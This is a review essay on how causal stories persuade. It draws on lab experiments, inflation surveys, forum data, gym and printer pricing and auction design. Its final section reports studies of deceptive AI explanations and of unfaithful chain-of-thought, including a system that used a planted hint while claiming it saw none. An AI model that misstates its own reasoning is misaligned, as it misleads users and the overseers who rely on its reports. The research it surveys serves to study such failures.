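A recommendation to choose blue more often, with no explanation, worked almost as well as the lever story. Charles and Kendall argue that many participants had already worked out the lever story for themselves, so this result may not count against the idea that explanations persuade. Before reading any advice, half of participants favoured blue and only a quarter favoured green. The bare recommendation also worked better with the first record, where people could find a pattern to justify it, than with the second.

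People's own theories also affected how they responded to the stories. Among participants who started near 50%, the lever story raised the share of blue choices by 10 points and the opportunity story lowered it by 8. Those who already leaned one way hardly reacted to a story that agreed with them, but moved 21 points when they read the opposite one. Part of that 21-point shift may just be extreme first answers moving back towards the middle.

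In another version, green really was better. The outcome was on two thirds of the time with green and one third of the time with blue, so the best policy was to choose blue only 25% of the time. Many people who read the lever story still chose blue more than half the time, which cost them money.

### When people hear both stories

Participants who saw both the lever story and the opportunity story made choices that fell between those of people who had seen only one. When Charles and Kendall asked how likely each story was to be true, participants gave both some probability in 92% of answers. This is hard to reconcile with theories in which people adopt one model and ignore the rest. It also differs from Aina and Schneider's finding that people most often use only the better-fitting model.

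One reason may be that Aina and Schneider's participants could copy a prediction from the slider, while the lever and opportunity stories recommended a colour without giving a number. Charles and Kendall also paid people for accurate ratings, so anyone who was certain of one story had a reason to give the other no weight. However, 40% of the answers were inconsistent because the two stories' probabilities added up to more than 100%. People who put more faith in the lever story chose blue more often, but this estimate comes from 158 people and is imprecise.

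Charles and Kendall found the same open-mindedness about real subjects. They gave 200 Republicans and Democrats pairs of stories on ten topics, including taxation and space exploration. On gun rights, one story was that arming citizens puts guns in the hands of criminals, and the other was that it protects citizens from criminals who already have them. People gave weight to both stories in 94% of the answers. But the question was how often each story holds, so a person could have given weight to both because they thought one was true in some places and the other elsewhere.

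### False stories without a persuader

Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume in their basic theory that receivers can't invent models. Charles and Kendall tested this by asking 201 people to study the records and write advice for later participants, and paid them for advice that the readers rated helpful. With the first record, about half of the usable advice claimed a causal effect that didn't exist. Around 15% of participants came up with the lever story, and only 2% with the opportunity story. With the record that had no correlations, almost nobody wrote either story.

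The writers mostly followed their own advice, so they seem to have believed it. Charles and Kendall then showed some of this advice to 401 new participants, and it shifted their choices about as much as the researchers' own stories had shifted other participants' choices. A false causal story can therefore start and spread even if no one gains from the mistake.

People made all of these choices within minutes of getting the advice, so they don't show how long the effect of a story lasts. Ambuehl and colleagues point to psychological research that spread similar tasks over days or weeks and often found the same general patterns, but that research studied how people learn causes from experience rather than from advice.

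### Checking advisers against the data

Voters in a referendum have to pick a side, so they cannot average two competing stories. Ambuehl and Thysen (2025), in *Choice with Competing Models*, studied this kind of choice with 414 people in a Zurich laboratory. In each round, two advisers recommended different investments, and each had a causal model linking the investment, the participant's bonus and two coloured counters. In the 14 main rounds, one adviser's model was correct. Participants could open any of 18 charts showing how the variables were related, but had no help deciding which charts mattered.

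Suppose an adviser says that the investment affects the red counter, which affects the bonus. If a chart shows no relation between the investment and the red counter, the adviser must be wrong. A harder test is to look only at cases with the same number on the red counter. If the investment affects the bonus only through the counter, the two should be unrelated in those cases.

Participants chose the correct adviser in 10 of the 14 rounds on average, compared with the 7 expected from guessing. Ambuehl and Thysen estimate from the pattern of choices that about three fifths of people used both kinds of test to discard wrong models. Another quarter noticed only some of the contradictions, and the remaining sixth made no consistent use of the data. Even the best group chose at random in roughly one round in five.

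Tripling the payments did not raise the estimated share of people who used both tests, which was 65% with low stakes and 57% with high stakes. Those who did not use both therefore probably lacked the ability rather than the motivation.

People did well because they looked for contradictions instead of doing calculations. The typical participant opened four of the 18 charts, often the ones on which the advisers disagreed. One chart showed directly how the bonus varied with the investment. People could have used it to estimate the best investment without any causal model, but they opened it only about a quarter of the time.

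Ambuehl and colleagues describe a similar advantage of causal thinking in medicine. People often overestimate the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer, because they forget how rare the disease is. They are less likely to make this mistake if they learn that harmless cysts cause the false positives, which gives them a cause other than cancer for a positive result.

The Zurich result may not describe what people do at home. In Ambuehl and Thysen's online pilots, more than 80% of participants did not open a single chart. In an earlier experiment with a different design, reported in *Choosing between Causal Interpretations* (2024), they found that almost 40% of students consistently chose the correct explanation, but only 5% of a sample of the American public did. Three quarters of the public sample made no effective use of the data.

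### Hope or caution

Eliaz and Spiegler's theory implies that people who cannot tell which adviser is right will follow the one who promises more. In the Zurich experiment, only about 4% of participants did so. About 18% chose cautiously, either by preparing for the worst case or by investing as little as possible, and a similar share picked at random.

Few people revealed such preferences, though, because most could identify the correct adviser. Ambuehl and Thysen therefore ran a second part in which they hid the models and data and showed only what each adviser predicted. In this part, a third of participants followed the more hopeful adviser, and two thirds chose cautiously.

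Confusion seems to explain much of that hope. Suppose adviser A predicts that his own plan will earn 72 francs and B's will earn 42, while adviser B predicts 48 francs for his own plan and 18 for A's. A quick reader sees two high numbers next to A and two low ones next to B. But A's plan earns only 18 francs if B is right. B's plan is much safer because it earns at least 42 francs whichever adviser is right. When Ambuehl and Thysen listed the possible earnings of each plan side by side, the share who made the hopeful choice fell from a third to a tenth.

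Ambuehl and Thysen's earlier experiment gives the theory more support. Over 40% of participants from the American public followed the explanation that promised the most, as did 15% of students. But the experiment did not tell participants what would happen if they followed one explanation and the other was true, and Ambuehl and Thysen now suspect that this made such choices more common.

Politicians don't usually mention what would happen under their plans if their opponents were right, so the less informative design may be closer to politics. People in that setting might act as the theory predicts without preferring hopeful stories. If so, a debate that made each side explain what would happen if it were wrong could make hopeful stories less attractive.

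### What households blamed for inflation

Laboratory participants have no history with triangles and counters, but most Americans had a theory about why prices were rising in 2021. Andre, Haaland and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives about the Macroeconomy*, asked people to explain the rise in their own words, and trained assistants turned each answer into a causal graph. A person who wrote that the pandemic had disrupted supply chains and so raised prices would get this one:

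pandemic → supply chain problems → inflation

The surveys and experiments together covered more than 10,000 American households. The first survey, in November 2021, compared 1,029 of them with 111 academic economists:

| Cause mentioned | Households | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Any problem with supply | 57% | 90% |
| Any increase in demand | 32% | 84% |
| Government spending | 17% | 50% |
| Loose monetary policy | 5% | 38% |
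| Government mismanagement | 32% | 1% |
| Price gouging | 8% | 0% |

The economists usually named both supply and demand causes, while most households named only one kind. Among households, Republicans were 38 percentage points more likely than Democrats to blame government mismanagement, and Democrats were 26 points more likely to blame the pandemic.

These explanations were fairly stable from day to day. When 384 people answered the same question again three days later, the causes they named correlated 0.63 with their first answers. But big events changed them quickly. In the March 2022 survey, the month after Russia invaded Ukraine, 28% of households mentioned the war, and the share that blamed energy was also 28%, up from 12% in January.

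People's explanations of past inflation correlated with their forecasts. The average household expected inflation of 4.9% over the next year. Other things being equal, those who blamed government mismanagement expected 1.2 percentage points more than those who did not, and those who blamed energy expected 0.7 points more. People who blamed pent-up demand (spending that households put off during the lockdowns) expected inflation to be 0.6 points lower five years later. Altogether, the causal graphs accounted for about 10% of the variation in one-year forecasts.

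These are correlations, so the explanation may not have caused the forecast. Andre and colleagues controlled for income, education and political views, but a person who is gloomy about the country may both blame the government and expect high inflation.

### What supplying an explanation did to forecasts

To isolate the effect of the explanation, Andre and colleagues ran three experiments in which they randomly assigned which one each participant read. In April 2022, some participants read that pent-up demand had caused the inflation, and others read that the energy crisis had. The first group expected significantly lower inflation over the following year than the second, presumably because people can catch up on postponed spending only once.

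The second experiment took place in June 2022, after the Federal Reserve had tightened monetary policy substantially. Participants who read that loose monetary policy had contributed to inflation expected lower future inflation than those who read about energy. This makes sense if participants reasoned causally, since the Federal Reserve had already begun to reverse its loose policy but could do little about a shortage of gas.

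The third experiment comes closest to separating a causal model from a vivid story. Some participants read that government spending had driven inflation, and others read about energy. They then saw a forecast that government spending would grow either slowly or quickly. A forecast of faster growth significantly raised expected inflation only among those who had read that spending was to blame. This difference is hard to explain if the stories worked only by alarming people. The spending story may also have worked by drawing attention to spending, a simpler effect than supplying a model, though the two are closely related in practice.

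### Paying for an explanation

Blesse, Gruendler and colleagues (2025), in *The Demand for Economic Narratives*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans when the risk of recession seemed unusually high. On average, people would pay more than $4 for an explanation of the economic situation, more than they would pay for a numerical forecast. Most wanted the explanation for its own sake, and fewer said they had a practical use for it.

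The explanations improved people's understanding of what drives recessions and changed their beliefs about the economy and spending, but had only a minor effect on their numerical forecasts. The study's registration, Blesse (2024), *Do We Need Another Expert?*, describes this part as measuring the causal effect of providing an explanation. The result is weaker than the one Andre and colleagues found for inflation, perhaps because they compared people who had read explanations with opposite implications. Two experts who both describe the risk of recession may leave readers with similar forecasts even if they explain it differently.

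*The Willingness to Pay for Economic Narratives* (Gründler, 2025), a summary of the same project, reports that people preferred explanations backed by expert consensus to ones that confirmed their existing beliefs. This counts against the view that people mainly look for stories that fit their beliefs. But the explanations came from economists, and people may be less open-minded when they choose between a newspaper that supports their views and one that opposes them.

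### What people remember

An explanation's effect on a forecast may not last until the next day. Thomas Graeber, Christopher Roth and Florian Zimmermann studied this in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024). Participants learned about reviews of imaginary products and then judged how likely it was that a randomly chosen review was positive. For some products they got a statistic, such as how many of the reviews were positive, and for others a story describing one reviewer's experience.

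Over a day, the effect of the statistics on people's beliefs shrank by 73%, while the effect of the stories shrank by only 32%. The experiment shows that the form of the information caused the difference. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann attribute it to memory. A question about a restaurant reminds people of a meal in a restaurant much more easily than of a percentage, which resembles every other percentage they have heard.

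This effect comes from vivid content, which a causal model may lack. One customer's bad dinner would be just as memorable if nobody knew why the food was bad. A statistic can outweigh an anecdote when people first hear it but have less influence the next day. The lasting effect of false stories in Musolff and colleagues' experiments may have the same cause.

A persuader who wants a causal model to last could attach it to a memorable case. For example, a politician who blames crime on immigration may do better to describe one crime than to explain how immigration would cause crime. A fact-checker who replies with the crime rate may convince readers at first, but the story's advantage over the statistic grows by the next day.

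### Story-like arguments on a forum

On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, users post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and reply with a delta symbol to any comment that changes their mind. In *ARGUS*, Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026) analysed 963,253 comments on posts from 2013 to 2015. They had seven annotators judge whether each of 620 posts and comments contained a story, then used these judgements to train a program that scored the rest.

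Comments that were more like stories earned deltas more often. After adjusting for comment length and differences between users, an increase of one standard deviation in the story score went with 57% higher odds of a delta. Only about 1.1% of comments earn a delta, so this increase would raise the rate to just under 2%.

The result is a correlation. People probably tell personal stories more often in some discussions than in others, and original posters may be easier to persuade in those discussions. A post about dating invites stories and may come from someone who wants advice, while a post about tax law may do neither. A delta also records only what the poster said at the time, so it doesn't show whether the new opinion lasted.

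Two earlier analyses of the same forum, which both used the same program to detect stories, found weaker or more limited effects. One only sorted comments into stories and non-stories, while the other also considered how confident the program was in each decision. Nabhani and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no measure loses information, but comments that their own yes-or-no measure classed as stories had 86% higher odds of a delta, so lost information can't fully explain the weaker results. Their program may also have differed from the earlier one in what it classed as a story.

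Nabhani and colleagues also scored separate features of the comments. Features that engage the reader, such as curiosity about missing details and suspense about what will happen, were together associated with 80% higher odds of a delta for each standard deviation. Clear characters and a sequence of events were associated with only 9% higher odds. None of these features measures whether a comment explains what caused what. A dry account of how rent control affects housing supply would score low even if its causal model were excellent, so the study is evidence about vividness.

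### A film on tour

A historical case gives stronger evidence that a story can change behaviour, and for much longer. *The Birth of a Nation*, a silent film from 1915, portrays the Ku Klux Klan as the heroes who rescued the American South after the Civil War. The film toured the country for five years, reaching counties at different times. The economist Desmond Ang used this schedule in a 2023 study named after the film, and found that lynchings and race riots in a county rose to about five times their usual level in the month after the film arrived.

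The organisers might have sent the film to places where racial hatred was already growing. Ang addressed this problem in his study of the film's longer-term effects by using the fact that counties with suitable theatres before its release were more likely to get it. He concludes that the film substantially increased support for the Klan in the 1920s. This estimate is causal as long as the older theatres did not encourage the Klan in some other way. The counties on the tour still had more hate groups and hate crimes a century later.

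*The Birth of a Nation* tells a false causal story, in which Black political power brings disorder and the Klan's violence ends it. It also has battles, a chase and a heroine in danger, and audiences watched it together in crowded theatres. Ang's design can show the combined effect of the screenings, but not how much of it came from the causal story. The effect could also last for decades without anyone remembering the plot, because a local Klan that recruited members after the screenings could sustain the hostility by itself.

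## How do firms and other designers profit from mistakes they can predict?

An electricity company whose customers misread its tariff can profit by predicting the mistake and setting its prices accordingly. Unlike a film-maker, it doesn't have to put a story in front of an audience. *Behavioral Contract Theory*, a survey of research on contracts and psychology, uses the term "exploitative contracting" for contracts whose main purpose is to take advantage of customers' mistakes. Auction houses and employers can also profit from mistakes by choosing which records people learn from.

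### A gym membership

Suppose a gym member values each visit at $12 and expects to go eight times a month, but will go only four times. The gym sells single visits for $10. Eight would cost $80, so she accepts any flat monthly fee up to $80. If the gym charges $80, she pays $20 for each visit she makes.

Her four visits are worth $48 to her, so she loses $32 a month. She would have gained $8 by paying for each visit, so the mistake costs her $40 a month, all of which goes to the gym. The option to pay by the visit protects her a little even though she never uses it, because without it she would accept a fee of up to $96, the value she puts on eight visits.

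DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, found real members in much the same position. They had attendance and billing records for 7,752 members of three clubs in New England. The table compares the example with the 866 people who started on a monthly contract and paid at least $70 a month, over their first six months:

| | Example | Monthly members |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly fee | $80 | $75 |
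| Expected visits per month | 8 | 9.5 |
| Actual visits per month | 4 | 4.4 |
| Price per actual visit | $20 | $17 |
| Price per visit without a membership | $10 | $10 |

Four out of five of these members would have saved money by buying ten-visit passes.

The weakest figure is the 9.5 expected visits, because it comes from 48 gym-goers in a Californian shopping mall, not from the members. A later experiment, which Quartz reported in *The Surefire Way to Motivate Yourself to Go to the Gym*, recorded forecasts and attendance for 836 new members of one gym. On average they predicted three visits a week, but after eight weeks they were going about once a week.

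Overconfidence may not be the whole explanation. DellaVigna and Malmendier asked the people in the mall to imagine that they expected only five visits a month, and 18 of the 48 still preferred a $70 monthly contract to the pass. Some people may want a flat fee because it makes each visit free, which encourages them to go. That would not explain why monthly members let an average of 2.3 full months go by between their last visit and the end of their contract, at a cost of $187. To cancel, members had to send a letter or go to the club. Pressure from sales staff could explain most of the findings, which DellaVigna and Malmendier accept, but it could not explain the inflated forecasts.

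### Letting customers sort themselves

A gym can earn more if it knows which customers are most wrong about themselves, and it can find out by offering a choice of contracts. In *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2006) work out the most profitable set of contracts to offer when customers differ only in how well they foresee changes in their own tastes.

Suppose everyone who joins a gym values a full month of exercise at $100, but will lose the urge once the month begins. After that, only a $300 penalty would get them to go. Customers differ in how confident they are that they will stay keen. The gym offers three plans:

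| Plan | Cost with full attendance | Cost otherwise | Customers who choose it | What they do and pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | $80 | $380 | Less than 80% confident | Attend and pay $80 |
| Refund | $40 | $140 | 80% to 90% confident | Stay at home and pay $140 |
| Big refund | $30 | $230 | More than 90% confident | Stay at home and pay $230 |

The strict plan is a good deal for people who correctly predict their own behavior, because its penalty makes them do what they wanted to do when they signed. The other two plans are bets on whether the customer will attend, and the gym already knows whether they will. Someone who is 95% confident of attending expects to come out $55 ahead on the big-refund plan but loses $230.

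Eliaz and Spiegler prove that this pattern holds generally in their theory. The firm serves every customer, gives relatively sophisticated customers the commitment they want, and earns more from customers who are more naive. It doesn't need to know in advance who is naive, because customers reveal this through the contracts they choose.

Borrowers who are only slightly wrong about their own self-control can still lose a lot, according to *Exploiting Naivete about Self-Control in the Credit Market*. Suppose a borrower thinks a $50 late fee would be enough to make her repay on time, when it would really take $55. A lender can set the fee at $52 and offer her a loan that looks cheap, because she is sure she will repay on time. She then repays late and pays the fee. She also borrows too much because she underestimates the loan's cost.

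### Hidden prices

Buyers pay some prices only after the initial purchase, such as the price of ink for a printer. A careful buyer assumes that a hidden price is high, so if every buyer were careful, sellers would have no reason to hide these prices. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) studies what happens when some buyers don't think about them at all.

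Suppose a printer costs $100 to make, and its maker earns a $60 markup from each owner who buys the maker's ink. Half of buyers never think about ink and end up paying the markup. The other half avoid it by finding cheap refills, which takes $20 worth of trouble. Makers then earn an average of $30 per buyer on ink, so competition pushes the price of a printer down to $70. Excluding the cost of producing the ink, unaware buyers pay $130 in total, while informed buyers pay $70 and go to $20 worth of trouble, for a total of $90.

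A rival now offers a printer for $100, with no markup on the ink, and advertises what other makers charge for theirs. An unaware buyer who sees the advertisement learns that she was about to pay $130. But once she knows about ink prices, she can buy the $70 printer and look for refills, as informed buyers do. That costs her $90, so the rival still loses the sale. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing", and it applies even if advertising is free.

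The curse requires enough unaware buyers. If only a quarter of buyers were unaware, makers would earn an average of $15 on ink and sell printers for $85. Informed buyers would then pay $105 in total and prefer the honest printer. With these numbers, hidden prices persist as long as more than a third of buyers are unaware of them.

The makers earn no profit because they use everything they earn on ink to lower printer prices. Sarver (2024) points out in the lecture notes *Shrouded Attributes* that competition can remove profits and still leave the inefficient contracts in place. Here the waste is the $20 of trouble that half of buyers take to avoid a markup that serves no purpose.

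### Removing names from past bids

Gyms and printer sellers profit from mistakes their customers already make. A designer can also create a mistake by choosing what people observe, without telling them anything false. *Manipulative Auction Design* (Jehiel 2010) shows how an auction house could do this by choosing what to reveal from its record of past bids.

Suppose an auction house sells similar cameras every week. Two new bidders come each week, a collector who values the camera at about $200 and a casual buyer who values it at about $100. In a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, the camera sells for about $100. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays his own bid, a collector who could study the full record would see that casual buyers never bid more than about $100. He would bid just above that, so the camera would again sell for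 about $100.

Now the house runs first-price auctions and publishes every past bid, but not which kind of bidder made it. Half of the bids are about $100 and the rest are higher. The collector concludes that his rival is as likely to be another collector as a casual buyer. If he bids just over $100, he expects to win half the time and gain $100 when he does, which is worth $50 on average. If he bids $150, he expects to win every time and gain $50. Once bidding has settled down, collectors' bids range between these two figures in such a way that every bid in the range seems to be worth the same $50. The average is about $131. (Jehiel's own footnote implies $125, but it leaves out one of the two terms in his formula.)

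The collector always faces a casual buyer, so he overpays by about $31. Every published bid was real, and the camera still goes to the person who values it most. Jehiel proves that when two bidders' valuations follow different distributions, removing the names from the published bids always raises more revenue than a second-price auction.

An anonymous record can lower revenue when there are more bidders. If two collectors compete with one casual buyer, a second-price auction already brings in about $200. With an anonymous record, each collector would underestimate his rivals and bid less.

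A seller can go further by running two kinds of auction and publishing all the bids together, so that bidders in one kind learn from behaviour in the other. Jehiel proves that some such mixture earns more than the best possible auction would if bidders understood each other's behaviour. But if buyers can back out after hearing the price, and the seller's own valuation lies within the range of theirs, the seller can never collect everything they would have been willing to pay. The published bids have to be real, and the more often the seller runs the profitable kind of auction, the larger the share of published bids that come from it and the smaller the bidders' mistake. Jehiel acknowledges that these mixtures don't resemble existing auctions, though eBay and treasury auctions have published bids in this anonymous form.

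### Behaving well until it matters

People make the same kind of mistake about each other when they know how someone usually behaves but overlook how the behavior depends on the situation. Psychologists call this the fundamental attribution error. *A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010) models how others can exploit this error and applies the model to bargaining.

One example in the earlier working paper *Towards a Theory of Deception* (2005) is the belief that liars avoid eye contact. Suppose 40% of people are honest and like to look others in the eye. The other 60% are manipulative and find it slightly unpleasant, so they do it only when they have something to gain, which is in a quarter of their meetings. Someone who knows these overall habits expects 40 honest people and 15 manipulative ones out of every 100 to look her in the eye, so she puts the chance that a person who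 does so is honest at 40/55, or 73%. But in a meeting where the other person has something to gain, everyone makes eye contact, so the chance is still 40%.

Such a mistake can hurt even a player who could have protected herself without knowing anything about her opponent. In another example, two people play a game twice, and whatever one wins the other loses. The second player could hold the first to an average of 7.8 points over the two rounds by varying her moves correctly. Half of first players are naive and always choose "up". The other half are shrewd and choose "up" in the first round and "down" in the second. The second player knows only that shrewd players choose "up" half the time.

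When she sees "up" in the first round, she raises the chance that her opponent is naive from a half to two thirds, and prepares for another "up". A shrewd opponent, who won 5 points in the first round, then plays "down" and wins 7 more, for a total of 12. Her information about shrewd players was correct on average across the two rounds but wrong for each one.

*An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021) tested the idea on people who exchanged messages over several periods, one of which mattered much more than the others. About a quarter of the time, senders who stood to gain from misleading the receiver told the truth until the key period and then lied. This earned more than any other strategy senders used. Most receivers who had not yet caught a lie showed no special caution in the key period. Ettinger and Jehiel can account for the results by assuming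 that three quarters of participants reasoned from overall habits in this way.

### How far true records can mislead

A designer who relies on accurate records also reveals how often he uses his trick. Spiegler shows how this limits a firm that pays for favourable reviews. Suppose half its products are good and half are bad. A good product earns one star, a bad one earns none, and sponsorship adds a star. Readers know what share of reviews is sponsored, but they assume that sponsorship is unrelated to quality.

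The firm gains most by sponsoring half of the reviews of its bad products and none of the others, so that a quarter of all reviews are sponsored. Readers who see one star then put the chance that the product is good at 75%, when it is really 67%. Three quarters of reviews have one star and the rest have none, so the average product appears to have a 56% chance of being good instead of 50%. The firm achieves this gain of one sixteenth only if sponsorship costs nothing. If it sponsored every review of a bad product, readers would know that half of all reviews were sponsored and would put the chance that a one-star product is good at only 50%, so the firm would gain nothing.

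Like the hawks' opportunity story, the readers' causal graph is imperfect, because it has no arrow between quality and sponsorship. A reader who believed that firms only reward good reviews after they are written would also be wrong, but his graph would be the chain quality → review → sponsorship. That graph is perfect, so his estimates would be right on average and the firm couldn't raise its average reputation by sponsoring reviews. Spiegler also proves that even an imperfect graph gives estimates that are right on average if all the variables are jointly normal.

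In his other example, the designer is a central bank. Output rises only when inflation is higher than the public expected, and the public wrongly believes that monetary policy has no effect on output. If the bank always followed the same policy, the public would forecast inflation correctly. By varying its policy at random, the bank can keep the average forecast too low and so raise average output.

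People whose estimates are right on average can still waste money on the wrong products, for example if they overrate bad products and underrate good ones by the same amount. The theorem also assumes that people fit their models to accurate long-run data. A new gym member has no attendance record, or doesn't use the one she has, and judging by DellaVigna and Malmendier's figures, she will probably misjudge how often she'll go by a factor of about two.

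### Losses, rivals and rules

The gym member's attendance contradicts her forecast every month, unlike the experience of a learner in a Berk–Nash equilibrium, whose wrong model survives any amount of it. Whether she acts on this evidence seems to depend on her contract. The clubs also sold annual contracts, which ended after twelve months unless the member signed up again. Annual members who paid full price made 4.4 visits a month in their first year, while those who stayed for a second year made 6.0. People who had rarely gone let the contract expire.

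Monthly contracts renewed automatically, and the price per visit rose from $17 in the first six months to $23 in the next six. Monthly members paid extra for the right to leave at any time, yet they were 17% more likely than annual members to still be enrolled after 14 months. Over their whole membership, those who paid full price spent an average of $1,423 and could have saved $614 of that by using passes, while annual members lost nothing on average.

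The two groups chose their own contracts, so some of the difference in losses may come from the kind of people who chose each. The difference in enrolment is harder to explain that way, because annual members went more often in their first months, which should have made them more likely to stay. In the auction, bidders cannot learn from their losses, because Jehiel assumes that each bidder takes part only once.

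If gyms competed on the flat fee alone, competition would help the member in the first example. Gyms would bid the $80 down towards the cost of serving four visits, so her mistake would cost her little. Competition would not help the unaware printer buyer, who pays for the informed buyer's discount. In DellaVigna and Malmendier's survey of 97 Boston-area clubs, 87 sold monthly contracts with automatic renewal. Competition had therefore not driven out the contract on which members lost most, though the survey doesn't show how much the clubs earned from it.

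The gym data suggest one possible rule, that contracts expire unless the customer renews them. *Exploiting Naivete about Self-Control in the Credit Market* finds that another rule, a ban on penalties that jump at a deadline, can leave borrowers better off. If the penalty grew steadily with the length of the delay, a borrower who slightly misjudged her self-control would pay only slightly more than she expected. Neither source measures what a rule would achieve in practice, because the credit result is theoretical and the gym data come from customers' choices, not from a change in the law.

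A regulator could also teach every buyer about ink, which no printer maker can afford to do. Makers could then no longer earn the markup, so they would raise the price of a printer to $100. Previously unaware buyers would save $30 each. Buyers who already knew about refills would pay $10 more, so they would have a reason to oppose the rule.

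## Can explanations written by AI leave people with a wrong picture?

A printer buyer who has never thought about ink can now ask an AI system which printer is cheapest to run and get a reason with the answer. The reason can mislead her about printers if it sounds plausible but the recommended printer uses expensive ink. It can also mislead her about the AI system, which may have picked a printer because her question mentioned that brand first, while its explanation covers only running costs. She might then have the right printer but be wrong to trust the system's next recommendation.

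Misleading explanations were a concern before chatbots. In 2020, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani showed how misleading explanations of a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, could manipulate people's trust in it. In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) argue that research on explaining AI decisions provides ideal conditions for producing deceptive explanations. Most newer work concerns large language models, programs that learn to write text from huge amounts of it.

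### Predicting grades and incomes

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to make judgements about strangers based on facts about them. Half judged whether a student would pass a course, using facts such as study time and absences. The others judged whether a person's income was above a certain level, using facts such as age and education. Everyone also saw predictions from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which were right roughly 70% of the time.

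One group saw only the prediction. The other three also read an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After some practice, participants each judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they were right.

Marusich and colleagues expected more persuasive explanations to make people follow the AI more often and judge less accurately. But accuracy did not differ measurably between the four groups. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The increase was borderline significant for the persuasive style and smaller still for the extreme one, perhaps because people found its exaggerated language unconvincing.

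Relying more on a system that was usually right did not improve people's accuracy, partly because the explanations increased their reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. People who saw only the prediction were better at noticing when to ignore it. This comparison was exploratory, but *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern in another experiment. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could be chance.

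### False headlines with reasons attached

GPT-4o's explanations supported its own best guess, but Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested explanations of claims that the researchers knew to be wrong. They asked 589 Americans to rate news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then reconsider after seeing feedback from an AI system. Half of the feedback was wrong. Some participants saw only a label, "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an older OpenAI system.

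One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The researchers got a deceptive explanation by having GPT-3 complete a sentence that began "This is TRUE because". The explanation described a nationwide bus tour to publicise a campaign called "Abortion Without Apology".

A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. The label accounted for about 70% of the total effect.

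Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that the deceptive explanations were more novel or emotional. The difference could also arise because people who already leaned towards the right answer had more room to move away from it than towards it. The study's registered plan did not include this comparison.

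### Fit, length and trust

In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, these readers would accept an explanation if it accounted for the facts better than their own. Marusich and colleagues' experiment tests that theory more closely, because everyone saw the same facts about each stranger. GPT-3's explanations often included new "facts", such as the bus tour, so they changed the apparent evidence as well as its interpretation.

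Some findings suggest that people check what an explanation claims. Danry and colleagues compared deceptive explanations that would support the label if true with those that would not. For false headlines, belief was 0.35 points lower when the explanation did not support the label, but there was no significant effect for true headlines. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. We would expect this if people test whether an explanation fits the data, since an explanation that contradicts itself cannot fit any data.

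An explanation's length seems to matter too. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate how likely answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Google's PaLM 2 were to be right. Each participant saw some answers with a long explanation, some with a short one, and some with only a statement of how sure the system was. For GPT-3.5, the typical long explanation had 115 words and the short one 34. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer.

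Long explanations didn't make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, a typical participant would be more confident in the right one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with only the statement of certainty. Guessing would give 50%. The systems' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, would be higher for the right answer between 75% and 78% of the time, depending on the system.

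This failure doesn't rule out persuasion by fit, because a false explanation can fit as well as the truth. The effect of length is harder to reconcile with the theory, although a longer explanation may contain more reasons.

In Danry and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted AI more were more affected by a wrong label, but their trust did not measurably change the extra effect of an explanation. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation.

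None of these experiments varied how well an AI explanation fit the facts while keeping its length and style the same. Barron and Fries did this for their advisers' stories, and a similar test with AI explanations would show how much of the explanations' effect comes from fit.

### Does the stated reasoning match what produced the answer?

Many recent AI systems write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Users who see these steps, or a summary of them, may naturally read them as a record of how the system reached its answer.

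Researchers often check whether an AI's explanation is misleading by planting a hint in the question. Suppose a system answers an exam question with B, but switches to C when a note in the question suggests C. Its written steps derive C from the laws of chemistry without mentioning the note that changed its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews tests from 2023 and 2025 in which this happened frequently. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which the system wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" after using one.

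Researchers can also tamper with the steps. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes tests that insert a mistake or replace the steps with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the system probably didn't need the steps. Research from 2026 also found that systems often keep writing steps long after they have settled on an answer.

Other results are more reassuring. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which three reasoning systems (QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1) were substantially more faithful than systems without reasoning training, though it used only one kind of hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the system needs it to get the answer. A hint often makes reasoning unnecessary, so tests with hints may make the written steps look less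 reliable than they are on a long calculation. The results also depend on which program judges whether the steps mention the hint (*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, 2026), so a single percentage for a system's faithfulness would mean little.

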